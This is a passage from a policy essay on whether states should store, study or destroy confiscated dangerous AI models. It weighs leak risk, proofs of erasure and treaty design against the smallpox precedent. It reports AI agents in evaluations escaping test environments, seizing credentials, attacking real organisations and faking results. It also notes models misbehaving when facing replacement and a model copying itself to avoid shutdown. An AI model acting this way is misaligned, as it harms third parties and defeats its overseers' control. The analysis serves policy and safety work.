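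This level of security would also hinder research. RAND acknowledges that its proposed centres would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Under the draft standard, staff would have to test and digitally sign every piece of code before running it near the weights. These rules suit an organisation that runs a finished model for a settled purpose. But researchers trying to understand an unfamiliar model change their tools constantly, so they would either press for exceptions or work slowly and risk producing results too late to be useful.

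### When a test causes the leak

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest evidence that studying a model can cause a leak. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The main one was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test contained 898 problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved correctly. The agents rarely gave up, and they got onto the internet to look for answers on other companies' systems. They took control of some of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

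OpenAI describes agents taking credentials and data, but does not describe them copying the prototype's weights. The company still lost control of a model through the model's own actions. A confiscated hacking model could do serious damage in this way even if its weights never left the custodian's building.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. One of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call let the test continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The company opened a security incident in early July, made repairs and resumed testing. Another alert on July 19 finally led to the discovery. OpenAI later concluded that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it had not been running on these tests,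 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A custodian could keep every safeguard on while testing a seized model, but that would often defeat the purpose of the test. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. Testing a seized model that way would show how it behaves under good supervision, but researchers who want to know what it could do for an attacker have to remove the safeguards, as the attacker would. OpenAI's experience suggests that they should still keep the outside monitoring and containment.

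State laboratories have the same difficulty. In the July tests in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The agents had internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything, and they did not attack AISI's own systems. The security team stopped all the tests within about an hour of noticing strange traffic, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

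METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The rate can't be calculated because nobody has published the number of tests in which such incidents could have happened. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments.

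A careful custodian could do better than OpenAI or AISI did by running a seized model on machines with no physical connection to the outside world. This would remove most of the danger from the model's own actions. Staff would still have to bring software in and take results out, and a capable model might put something harmful in those results. The remaining risk is hard to estimate, but it is probably much smaller than one would infer from the two July incidents alone.

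After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, according to an update to the company's first public account (OpenAI, 2026). This is a real case of sealing, though by a company rather than a state. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in the worst incidents. Letting them run the prototype would mean unsealing it and again accepting the risk that led OpenAI to seal it.

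### Whether a leak matters once others catch up

People who favour keeping seized models can reply that the danger of a leak does not last. RAND noted in 2024 that there is no point in guarding one copy of a model that anyone can download. A thief would also gain little from stealing a seized model once anyone can download a different one that is equally capable.

The two open-weight models that AISI compared with leading closed models trailed them in hacking ability by only four to seven months. OpenAI expected open models to soon reach abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

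AISI compared open-weight models with closed models that companies had already released. A confiscated model might be more capable than those if a company or a foreign state had trained it in secret. If it were four months ahead in hacking, and the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would need eight to eleven months to match it. That is still a short time compared with the four decades of smallpox storage.

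The risk of storing a model depends greatly on whether it becomes less dangerous over time. Suppose that a leak in the first year would do an amount of harm H, that this amount halves every year, and that the yearly chance of a leak at a single site is a small number p. The expected harm is then pH in the first year and halves each year after that. However long the state keeps the model, the total never exceeds 2pH, and about 97% of it comes in the first five years. If the danger did not fade, 40 years of storage would have an expected harm of nearly 40pH. On these assumptions, most of the risk comes from keeping a new model, and keeping an old one adds little. Unfortunately, research on the model is also most useful in the early years.

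The danger from a stolen hacking model fades mainly because equally capable models become available, and less because software owners repair the flaws it exploits. Repairs can take a long time to reach everyone. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits about two months before WannaCry struck. RAND gives a more extreme example, the SamSam ransomware, whose makers attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws that became known between 2010 and 2012. A stolen hacking model could therefore remain useful to criminals for years. The leak would add little harm only if they could already download an equally capable model.

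Some models besides child abuse image generators also stay dangerous as AI improves. A model might have learned something that other models never will, such as the layout of a particular power company's control systems or the contents of secret files. Benchmark scores would not show that it had. General progress in AI does not reproduce that information, so the model stays dangerous until the company changes its systems or the secrets become stale.

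Other models are dangerous because of how they behave. If a seized model tended to copy itself and resist shutdown, its escape would still be dangerous even after an equally skilled but obedient open-weight model became available. Barnett treats the release of autonomous models as a separate danger that would be almost impossible to reverse.

Even a short lead could have lasting effects if the stolen model can speed up AI research. Barnett warns that such a model may help to produce far more dangerous successors even if it is not itself capable of great harm. A thief with a few months' lead could use that time to build the next model, and would still have it after the public caught up with the stolen one. The first months of storage therefore matter even more for these models than in the halving example.

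The argument that a confiscated model becomes less dangerous over time also depends on other people being free to build and release equivalent models. If governments successfully prohibited a class of dangerous models, nobody could download an equivalent, and a thief would have as much reason to steal the confiscated one in ten years as today. So the better a prohibition works, the longer a confiscated model stays dangerous. Even an effective ban might not last for ever, though. The estimates Barnett collects suggest that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years, which would make an illegal training run much easier to hide.

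## Destroying a model: proof, finality and what is lost

Once a custodian has erased every copy it holds, it can no longer lose the model to theft or accident. But other governments may not believe the erasure happened, and copies may survive elsewhere. The state also gives up whatever it might later have learned from the model.

### Proving that one device is empty

Anyone can overwrite a file, but convincing a doubter is much harder, because a dishonest machine can report that it has deleted a file and keep it. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, found a way to check without trusting the machine's report. It relies on the fact that a device with a fixed amount of memory has to discard old data to make room for new data. The check works like this:

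1. An inspector's computer generates enough random bits to fill all the device's writable memory.
2. The device receives the bits and writes them over whatever it held before.
3. The device sends the bits back.
4. The inspector's computer compares them with the originals. If they all match, the device must have stored every one, which left no room for anything else.

The bits must be random so that the device cannot compress them. If the inspector sent a billion zeros, a rigged device could store only their count and use the rest of its memory to keep the old file.

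Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a short code that it calculates from all the bits. A device could cheat by calculating the code as the bits arrived and discarding each one after use. To prevent this, the calculation requires a key that comes at the end of the message, so the device must store all the bits before it can start. On a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the bits took about 59 seconds and the fastest version of the calculation took 28.

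The proof assumes that the inspector knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device has no outside help. These assumptions are reasonable for a cheap sensor infected with malicious software, because its owner wants it clean. They are much less reasonable for a state suspected of hiding an AI model, since the state owns the hardware and could add a memory chip that the inspector doesn't know about.

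A device with outside help can easily defeat the basic proof. It forwards the random bits to another computer, leaves its own memory untouched, and gets the right answer from that computer. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proved that no protocol can guarantee erasure if a distant helper faces no restrictions. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) restricts the helper through timing. The inspector asks a series of questions and times each answer, and answers from a distant helper would arrive too late.

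Most of this work concerns tiny devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers and found them feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds. The largest microcontroller had 440 kilobytes of memory, and a one-terabyte AI model is more than two million times bigger. The protocols' designers also wanted only to remove malicious software, not to defeat a forensic laboratory that looks for traces of overwritten data.

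Engineers have started adapting the method to AI hardware. In samdorey's version, described in *Memory Wipes*, the inspector sends only a short random seed, and the machine calculates the filling data from it. Each value depends on earlier ones, so recalculating a value takes a long time. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time for the machine to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. From tests on Nvidia hardware, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 compute tray, one unit of a modern AI server, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than a day, because disks slow down considerably when they write continuously.

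Large models are hard to hide from such random checks. In a rack with 500 terabytes of storage, a one-terabyte model takes up 0.2% of the space, so about 2,300 checks would give the inspector a 99% chance of hitting it. But an operator could move the model from disk to disk ahead of the wipe, so the inspector has to wipe everything at once, including memory in equipment such as network switches. Each machine needs some software to carry out the wipe, so a small part of it, which samdorey hopes to keep under a gigabyte, would not be wiped. That part would be too small for a one-terabyte model but could hold the key to an encrypted copy stored somewhere else.

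### Destroying keys and hardware

Erasure is a matter of degree, even when nobody cheats. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), a US standard for disposing of data, defines the aim as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". An office throwing out laptops can therefore erase less thoroughly than a state disposing of a model that foreign spies would pay millions for.

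Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarises the standard's main methods for destroying data. The mildest is to overwrite the storage that users can reach, which stops casual snooping. Stronger techniques are meant to prevent recovery even in a laboratory, and the most drastic is to shred or burn the device. Simple overwriting is a poor choice for model weights on a solid-state drive, because these drives keep spare areas that ordinary commands can't reach.

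If a custodian has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, one of the stronger techniques is to erase the key and leave the files where they are. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for storing what AI systems remember about their users, takes this approach because deleting data scattered across a cloud provider's machines is difficult and almost impossible to verify. Each item has its own key, and without the key the stored data is effectively random noise. For a seized model, destroying one key would make every backup encrypted with it unreadable, including any that the custodian had forgotten.

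This method requires proof that every copy of a very small file, the key, is gone, instead of every copy of a large one. A key is short enough to copy onto a piece of paper, and nobody can prove that no such paper exists. Someone may also have saved an unencrypted copy of the model while it was running, or may break the encryption years later. If an outside party manages the keys, a backup might survive there too. The final version of the guidelines, released by NIST in September 2025, clarifies when organisations may rely on externally managed keys.

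A custodian could reduce the doubt by splitting the key among several institutions, so that nobody can decrypt the files without every part. The files become unreadable once any holder destroys its part, so outsiders need to trust only one of the holders. They would still have to believe that nobody had combined the parts beforehand and saved the result.

Shredding the drives is easier for a witness to believe than a proof of secure erasure, because inspectors can watch it happen and don't need to follow any mathematics. But shredded metal doesn't show what the drives contained. Before the shredding, inspectors would have to compare the file's digital fingerprint with a record they trusted. If the only record came from the state itself, the state could shred a decoy. Proofs of secure erasure have the same weakness, because a device passes whether or not it ever held the dangerous model.

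### Proving that no copy remains

An inspector can test only the devices they know about, and the result would be the same whether or not there was another drive in a different building. This is why Barnett could still call the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem in 2026, sixteen years after Perito and Tsudik published their proof.

Ordinary training leaves copies and checkpoints on many machines, and Barnett adds that the developer is the hardest party to rule out as a thief. Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract weights by measuring side effects of its calculations, such as its power use, and developers have far better access than outsiders. The weights may also have been copied elsewhere before monitoring began. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, authorities should at least monitor what the developer runs on its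 chips, and should also keep watching for stolen weights.

When a state seizes a model and destroys it, the state can't be sure that the previous owner kept no copy, and other countries can't be sure that the state didn't keep one.

American deletion orders deal with the gap by relying on fear of punishment. Everalbum's sworn statements to the FTC, for instance, exposed whoever signed them to prosecution for lying. This is sensible for a company whose managers a US court can reach, but it would do little to reassure anyone about a foreign government. Even an honest manager may swear that a model has been deleted without knowing about a copy on a former employee's laptop.

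People are nevertheless a better source of evidence about hidden copies than machines are, because a secret copy is only useful if somebody knows about it, and each person who knows might talk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI, and note that both have strong precedents. They also argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. Interviews and whistleblowers are much less likely to reveal a copy that one person stores than one that a whole laboratory uses.

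Such evidence can lower the chance that a copy survives, but not to zero. Suppose inspectors initially put the chance of a hidden copy at 20%, and their search would find one 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 7%, which is the probability that a copy exists and the search misses it (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06) divided by the total probability of finding nothing (0.8 + 0.06 = 0.86). Whether 7% is low enough depends on what the copy could do.

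It is also difficult to find a copy by looking for the computers that run it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A stolen model may need only a few chips. The paper also cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a hidden model would need only a tiny share of them.

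### What survives destruction

In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials of smallpox virus that no official inventory listed. The room belonged to a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, and the vials dated from the 1950s. Tests at CDC showed that the virus in two of the vials could still grow, and CDC later destroyed all six.

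For decades the United States told the world that its only smallpox was in Atlanta. This was false, but nobody has found evidence that officials knew it. An honest custodian can therefore mislead others about what it holds, even when it holds something as notorious as smallpox.

It would be even easier to lose track of a copy of an AI model. Backup software copies files automatically, and someone who finds an old archive might not recognise the weights from the file name, whereas the scientists in Bethesda had labels to read. However, old drives fail, and an encrypted backup is useless without the key.

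Even a perfect search for copies can miss derivative models, such as those trained on the original's answers. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft technical document on protecting models, accepts that someone lawfully allowed to collect a model's ordinary answers can still train another model on them. Anyone who used the model before the seizure might have done so. A court could order the destruction of derivative models too, much as the Everalbum order covered models built partly from the disputed data, but officials would have to find them first. A derivative model will often have only some of the original's abilities, so the authorities should worry most about users who collected answers on the dangerous subject.

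The methods that produced the model also survive its destruction. Barnett collects estimates of the rate of progress, which imply that a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or in less than 14 months at the fastest. Destroying a model therefore delays its replacement, and the length of the delay depends heavily on whether governments also restrict research that reduces the number of chips needed for training.

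Smallpox could return in a similar way. In January 2018, David Evans's team published its synthesis of horsepox, a related virus that may no longer exist in nature. The team presented the work as a step towards a better vaccine, while critics feared that publishing it would help someone recreate smallpox. The synthesis made it hard to argue that destroying the last vials of smallpox would permanently prevent anyone from obtaining the virus.

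Destroying a seized copy of an open-weight model achieves almost nothing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very hard once the public or malicious actors have them. If police wipe the drive, the suspect can download the model again. Wiping a private fine-tuned version could still be worthwhile, because the suspect would have to repeat the training. Models shared within a small group fall in between. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, but would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded.

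### Whether destruction still matters

Some people conclude from facts like these that destroying a dangerous model is pointless because it will exist anyway. Others draw the opposite conclusion, that governments don't need to keep copies because scientists could recreate the model if they needed it.

The claim that destruction is pointless confuses reducing a risk with eliminating it. Let *c* be the chance that the custodian's copy leaks, and *h* the chance that someone causes the same harm with a copy from elsewhere. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one of these events is:

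1 − (1 − c)(1 − h)

Destroying the custodian's copy reduces this total by *c*(1 − *h*). If *c* is 5% and *h* is 20%, the total falls from 24% to 20%, so destruction removes most of the custodian's 5%. The benefit disappears only as *h* approaches 100%, which is roughly the case for an open-weight model. A rumour that a hidden copy exists is a much weaker reason to keep the official copy than open weights are.

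Delay is also useful. If criminals need two years to train an equivalent model, software companies have that long to find and fix the flaws it would exploit.

The claim that official copies are unnecessary fails for a different reason, which is that a model with the same abilities can't always replace the original. A substitute may be enough for researchers testing how well defences stand up to a strong hacking model, but those who want to understand why a particular model deceived its developers need the original, because repeating the training might not reproduce the fault. Recreating a prohibited model would also require the state to break its own rule or make an exception for itself, and the results might come too late to be useful.

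Researchers can't rely on hidden copies either. The Bethesda vials contributed nothing to smallpox research during their sixty or so years in storage, because the people who might have studied them didn't know they were there.

The easier a model is to reproduce, the less it matters whether the custodian keeps or destroys it, because keeping it preserves little knowledge and destroying it removes little danger. The decision matters most when a model is hard to reproduce, but it is also hardest then, because the research value and the harm from a leak are both likely to be high.

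### What a state gives up

Destroying the last copy of a model also gives up its option value, the benefit of waiting, which is one reason the smallpox stocks still exist. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed option value in decisions such as whether to build on wild land. They showed that someone who expects to learn more later should give up some immediate benefit to avoid a step that they can't undo, and deleting a model looks like such a step.

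A state can value the option of waiting by weighing the expected benefit of later research against the expected harm of a leak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers will one day need the model, and that the research would then bring 100 units of benefit. Sealing the model has an expected benefit of 10. If there is also a 0.5% chance that the model leaks while in storage, and a leak would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 5, so the state should seal the model. If a leak would do 3,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 15 and the state should destroy it. The two choices are equally good if a leak would do 2,000 units of harm.

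The example includes the harm from an irreversible leak, which people often leave out when they argue for keeping their options open. Sealing a model preserves the option to destroy it only while the storage stays secure, so storage and deletion both risk permanent loss. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore supports caution about both.

The result also depends on how long the model is stored. The 0.5% in the example was the chance of a leak over the whole period of storage. If it were the chance in each year, and a leak did 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm would be about 10 after two years, which cancels the benefit, and about 49 after ten. With these numbers, sealing makes sense only if the state expects to find out within two years whether it needs the model.

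The calculation should count only the benefit and harm that the custodian's copy adds. If researchers could get 80% of the research value from deliberately flawed models they built themselves, the expected benefit of keeping the seized model would fall from 10 to 2, and destroying it would be the better choice even at the lower figure for expected harm from a leak. If there was a 50% chance that somebody else would release an equivalent model anyway, a leak from the vault would add only about half as much expected harm.

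Nobody can supply reliable figures for a real model, but the calculation shows which disagreements matter. Two officials who value the research at 100 and 150 might still reach the same decision, but they are unlikely to if one thinks a leak would disrupt some hospitals and the other thinks it could disable a country's power grid. If the worst outcome did a million units of harm, an expected benefit of 10 would justify storage only if the chance of that outcome was below 1 in 100,000. RAND doubts whether anyone can protect weights from the most capable states, so no custodian could credibly promise a risk that low for a model such a state badly wanted.

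A state that erases a model's weights can keep its test results, the training logs and a digital fingerprint, but it can no longer run new tests on the model. Researchers can't predict every test they will later want to run. The UK AI Security Institute could replay the Mythos 5 attack only because the model still existed when the institute's researchers thought of the right test.

### Whether deletion could harm the model

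Some people think that deletion might also wrong the model itself. A being has interests if things can go well or badly for it, for instance because it can suffer or because its preferences matter morally. If an AI model has interests, permanently deleting it might harm it, perhaps by frustrating a preference to go on existing. This argument has some force even if it is uncertain whether models have interests, because a small chance of a serious wrong is still a reason to avoid it when doing so requires little sacrifice.

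Anthropic put this idea into practice in November 2025, when it committed to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of every model it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. Anthropic described the concern for models' welfare as speculative. Its other reasons were that some users value older models, that researchers can learn from them, and that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

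The last of these reasons might apply to confiscation. A model that expected the authorities to preserve its weights would have less reason to copy itself to another computer before they arrived. But this is very uncertain, because a model that wanted to achieve something in the world would gain little from being kept in storage. Anthropic's commitment is also a weak precedent for governments. It covers only the company's own models, which it already has commercial and scientific reasons to keep, and not prohibited models that a state has taken from someone else.

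Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote in an August 2025 essay that there was no evidence that current models are conscious, and he called research on their welfare premature and dangerous. He feared that people would mistake a convincing imitation of consciousness for the real thing and start campaigning for AI rights. If he is right about consciousness, and only conscious beings have interests, deleting a model harms nobody. His worry would also apply to confiscated models, because a public that saw deletion as killing might stop officials from erasing a dangerous one.

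Even if Suleyman is wrong about consciousness, sealing may do little for the model. It presumably experiences nothing while nobody runs it, so if nobody ever runs it again, it seems no better off than if the state had erased it. Sealing protects its interests only by preserving the chance that someone will run it later under good conditions. The argument also depends on what counts as the same individual. Deleting the last copy of a secret model would be final, but deleting one of a million identical copies of an open-weight model might harm nothing.

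Concern for a model's interests could also count against studying it. Researchers studying a dangerous model might deceive it, threaten it with deletion and run it thousands of times under pressure. If the model could suffer, this treatment might be worse for it than being erased.

If a confiscated model might have interests, the state has some reason to seal it rather than destroy it when a leak would do little harm, since keeping a drive in a safe costs very little. The state has much less reason to risk a serious leak for the model's sake, because a leak would hurt people, whose interests are not in doubt.

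## Whether the state that keeps the model gains unfair power

Even if the model never leaks, the state that keeps it gains an advantage over others. How unfair this is depends on whether the state can use the model, knows things that others don't, or can decide who else may have access.

### Use, knowledge and access

Using a model means running it for the state's own ends, such as breaking into a rival's networks. Study never requires this, because researchers can test a hacking model on isolated replicas of real systems. But study makes use easier. Both rely on the same files, chips and staff, and a researcher who shows that the model can break into a common make of router now has a working way to break into real ones. A state that keeps its copy sealed gains this advantage only if someone orders the copy unsealed.

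Studying a confiscated model will give the custodian knowledge, but it rarely requires the custodian to keep that knowledge secret. Some secrecy is reasonable. For example, publishing a list of unrepaired software flaws would help criminals, so the custodian should tell the software's owners first. Even if the custodian eventually shares everything, it can use what it learns before others can.

Someone has to decide who may access any kept copy, even a sealed one, but that person does not have to work for the state that holds the drive where it is stored. A state can also control access without having the model. In June 2026, the United States decided who could use two of Anthropic's models while the company kept the files.

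### What other countries objected to in 2011

All three advantages came up in the argument over smallpox, most openly at the World Health Assembly of May 2011. *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* (Lim, 2011) gives the fullest account, written by an observer at Third World Network, which was campaigning for destroying the virus stocks. Iran, speaking for the 22 countries of WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, asked for a fixed destruction date, an end to research with live virus, a complete ban on engineering the virus, and effective verification. It also wanted global ownership of the research results and equitable access to whatever came out of them. China asked for members to have access to the results, and the Philippines wanted WHO's advisory committee to be more transparent.

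In the speeches Lim describes, the critics wanted the knowledge, a say in the decision, and then the destruction of the virus, but none asked for a share of it.

Thailand argued that the smallpox stocks belonged to WHO, not to the United States or Russia. Hammond (2011), in *Smallpox Stocks Are Not National Assets*, uses history to support this claim, arguing that about thirty countries gave up their virus because the World Health Assembly asked them to. On this view, the American and Russian laboratories store the virus with the Assembly's permission, which it can withdraw.

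The paperwork is less clear about who owns the smallpox samples. Tucker's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* reports that seven countries replied when WHO surveyed those that had handed over samples. One said it still owned what it had sent, while the other six had waived their rights or had never mentioned them in the documents. Possession has mattered more than ownership in any case. Russia, for instance, moved its collection to Siberia without first getting WHO's approval.

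Other countries would have a weaker claim to a typical confiscated AI model, because the state took it from a suspect rather than receiving it from them. The smallpox complaint would fully apply only if several countries gave up their own models under a treaty and one or two powers then kept them.

The 2011 debate also showed how a custodian's knowledge can help it stay in control. WHO had two reviews, one of the science and one of what public health required. Scientists employed by the American and Russian governments wrote or co-wrote the scientific review. The public health review came from independent experts from every WHO region, none of whom belonged to the two laboratories or the ministries that run them. Lim adds that this group thought regulators could approve new drugs without tests on live virus, while the scientific review argued that such tests might be indispensable. The disagreement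 doesn't prove that the custodians were biased, since people who work with a virus know it best, but they supplied much of the evidence on whether they should keep it. A state that kept a secret AI model would have even more influence over such a review, because outsiders would have no equivalent of the virus's published sequence or related viruses to study.

The United States replied with its usual warning about hidden stocks. It supported destruction once the research was complete, and promised to conduct that research openly and share the results. Russia said it needed more time, that its laboratory was safe, and that destruction would be irreversible. These answers address safety and shared benefits, but not why these two countries in particular should have the virus.

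Nils Daulaire, a senior US health official, acknowledged that American officials also wanted their own supply of the virus in case terrorists used smallpox and more study became necessary, according to Medical Xpress (2011). Publishing results does not give other countries this advantage, because after an attack the two countries that hold the virus could begin experiments at once, while others would first have to ask for access.

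It is unclear how many other governments shared the complaint, because the Assembly never voted and published counts differ. A Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *Russia Can Keep Smallpox*, counted 27 countries behind the American position and seven behind Iran. Lim's account gives the critics far more support, because it includes every country in the regional groups that Iran and Saudi Arabia spoke for. Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda were among the sponsors of the American proposal, so the dispute did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. But David Heymann, a former senior WHO official, told Scientific American that many poorer countries saw the research as a potentially dangerous luxury, while richer ones worried more about a deliberate attack (*World Health Organization to Decide Fate of Smallpox Stocks*).

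The critics had interests of their own. CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011) reports that one obstacle in the talks was Iran's objection to a clause requiring every country to report any smallpox virus it had and what had happened to any it used to have. Tucker notes that the CIA had circumstantial evidence of undeclared virus in several countries, possibly including Iran. Nobody has confirmed this, and an objection to unequal possession can be sound even if the objector is hiding something. Governments with secret AI models would probably object in much the same way to another state keeping confiscated ones.

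The most serious charge against a custodian is that it used what it was keeping. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to the United States and told the CIA that the Soviet Union had developed a highly lethal strain of smallpox as a strategic weapon and produced several tons of virus. Tucker explains that the programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined. For part of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was also one of the two custodians WHO had approved to keep smallpox virus. The weapons scientists may not have needed the WHO collection, since a state that size could have found samples elsewhere. The case is therefore better evidence that a custodian may break its promises than that custody gave the Soviet Union a weapon.

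### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed plan for an AI treaty would give two countries more formal power than the smallpox arrangements did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to everyone's survival. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

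A technical body would administer the agreement under an executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus and could appoint and dismiss the head of the technical body. Either member could veto the body's decisions, and the council could amend the agreement for every party without the others' consent. By contrast, the United States and Russia, which hold the last known stocks of smallpox virus, have had to argue for keeping them before the World Health Assembly. It has more than 190 members, and smaller countries there could propose a deadline for destroying the stocks and block an American resolution.

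Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because their plan cannot work without both countries, and because a small council can respond quickly. They expect the council to expand to other powerful states, and would let it invite further countries to join its discussions and receive sensitive information, but not to vote.

During a monitored training run, the technical body could demand copies of the model, including the finished version. Its officials would test the model at the body's facilities or in monitored data centres. Governments might receive a summary of the results, but they could access a model they had not trained only if its owner agreed. On paper, this separates the three advantages well, because the body gains knowledge, member states gain some of it, and nobody gains the use of someone else's model without the owner's consent.

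Another article makes this less clear by requiring the technical body to pass everything it "receives or generates" to the United States and China, without filtering, to help them check compliance. The examples listed are declarations, reports, monitoring data and inspection results, and the article on testing deals more specifically with models, so the body would probably not have to hand over weights. But the wording does not exclude them. If the duty did include weights, both governments could obtain a copy of any monitored model that the technical body had asked for, wherever it was trained.

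The draft has no rule for the weights of a forbidden model. A government that discovers an illegal training run must report it and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Nothing requires the government to erase what the run has already produced, seal it, hand it over or let anyone study it. The rules for hardware are much stricter, and even a broken AI chip counts as working until officials have certified its destruction.

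The gap is widest where one country acts against another. As a last resort, a party could seize chip clusters in a country that was trying to build superintelligence, and might also take the model stored on the attached drives. The party would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not use the operation to gain territory, change a regime or extract resources. But the draft does not forbid the party to keep the model. The operation could end when "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI means artificial superintelligence) were surrendered or destroyed. That phrase might include model weights, but the draft doesn't specify who would receive them.

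The plan probably omits this because Scher and colleagues want to stop training before dangerous systems exist. They warn that once such systems exist, governments would also have to control how people run them, by more invasive means. But governments enforcing a ban will sometimes catch violators after they have already trained a model.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have governments prohibit possessing, transferring or using systems above the same 10^24 limit, for civilian and military purposes alike. Read literally, this would leave a state that seized such a system little choice but to destroy it, since keeping it would be possession and giving it away would be a transfer. The treaty also calls for an international agency to research highly powerful systems and learn how to control them. That agency would be the obvious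 place to study a seized model, but the ban on transfers contains no exception for delivering one.

### When one government is both defender and user

Governments already face a smaller version of this problem when an intelligence agency finds a flaw in widely used software. The agency can tell the manufacturer, which can then repair the flaw and make everyone safer. It can also keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign targets, but criminals or hostile states might find it too. The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such flaws, and the White House published the rules for that process in November 2017.

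An agency that learns of a previously unknown software flaw submits it for review, and other agencies have a few days to declare an interest. If they disagree, the case goes to a board with members from the intelligence agencies, the military, and civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations against how many people use the software and how much damage an attacker could do. It also considers the effect on American companies and foreign relations. Every year, the government must reconsider each flaw it has kept.

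The process gives defenders a say, which they would not have by default over a confiscated AI model. But the NSA, one of the main users of such flaws, runs its secretariat, and agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can keep some flaws from being disclosed. Outsiders also see very little of the results. The security journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but the government did not reveal how many it kept, so outsiders can't tell whether 39 is a large share of the total.

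EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the NSA and later used in the WannaCry attack, shows how strongly a state can be tempted to use a dangerous tool it holds. The Washington Post reported in 2017, citing former NSA employees, that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft about the flaw it exploited only after learning of the theft. Officials had debated disclosing the flaw earlier, but kept it secret because the tool was producing such valuable intelligence.

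A captured hacking model would strain this process. The board meets about once a month to consider individual flaws, and a capable model might find hundreds in a week. The process also has no procedure for handling the model itself. A disclosed flaw usually becomes useless to everyone once users install the repair, but releasing a model would give more people a hacking tool. An agency that held one would therefore have to destroy it, use it in secret, or quietly pass on the flaws it found, and an agency that passed on flaws could still hold some back.

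Intelligence agencies can benefit from frontier models early without confiscating them. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards and that experts from across the government can take part in the testing, including in classified settings. Axios reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The public record doesn't show what the NSA used it for.

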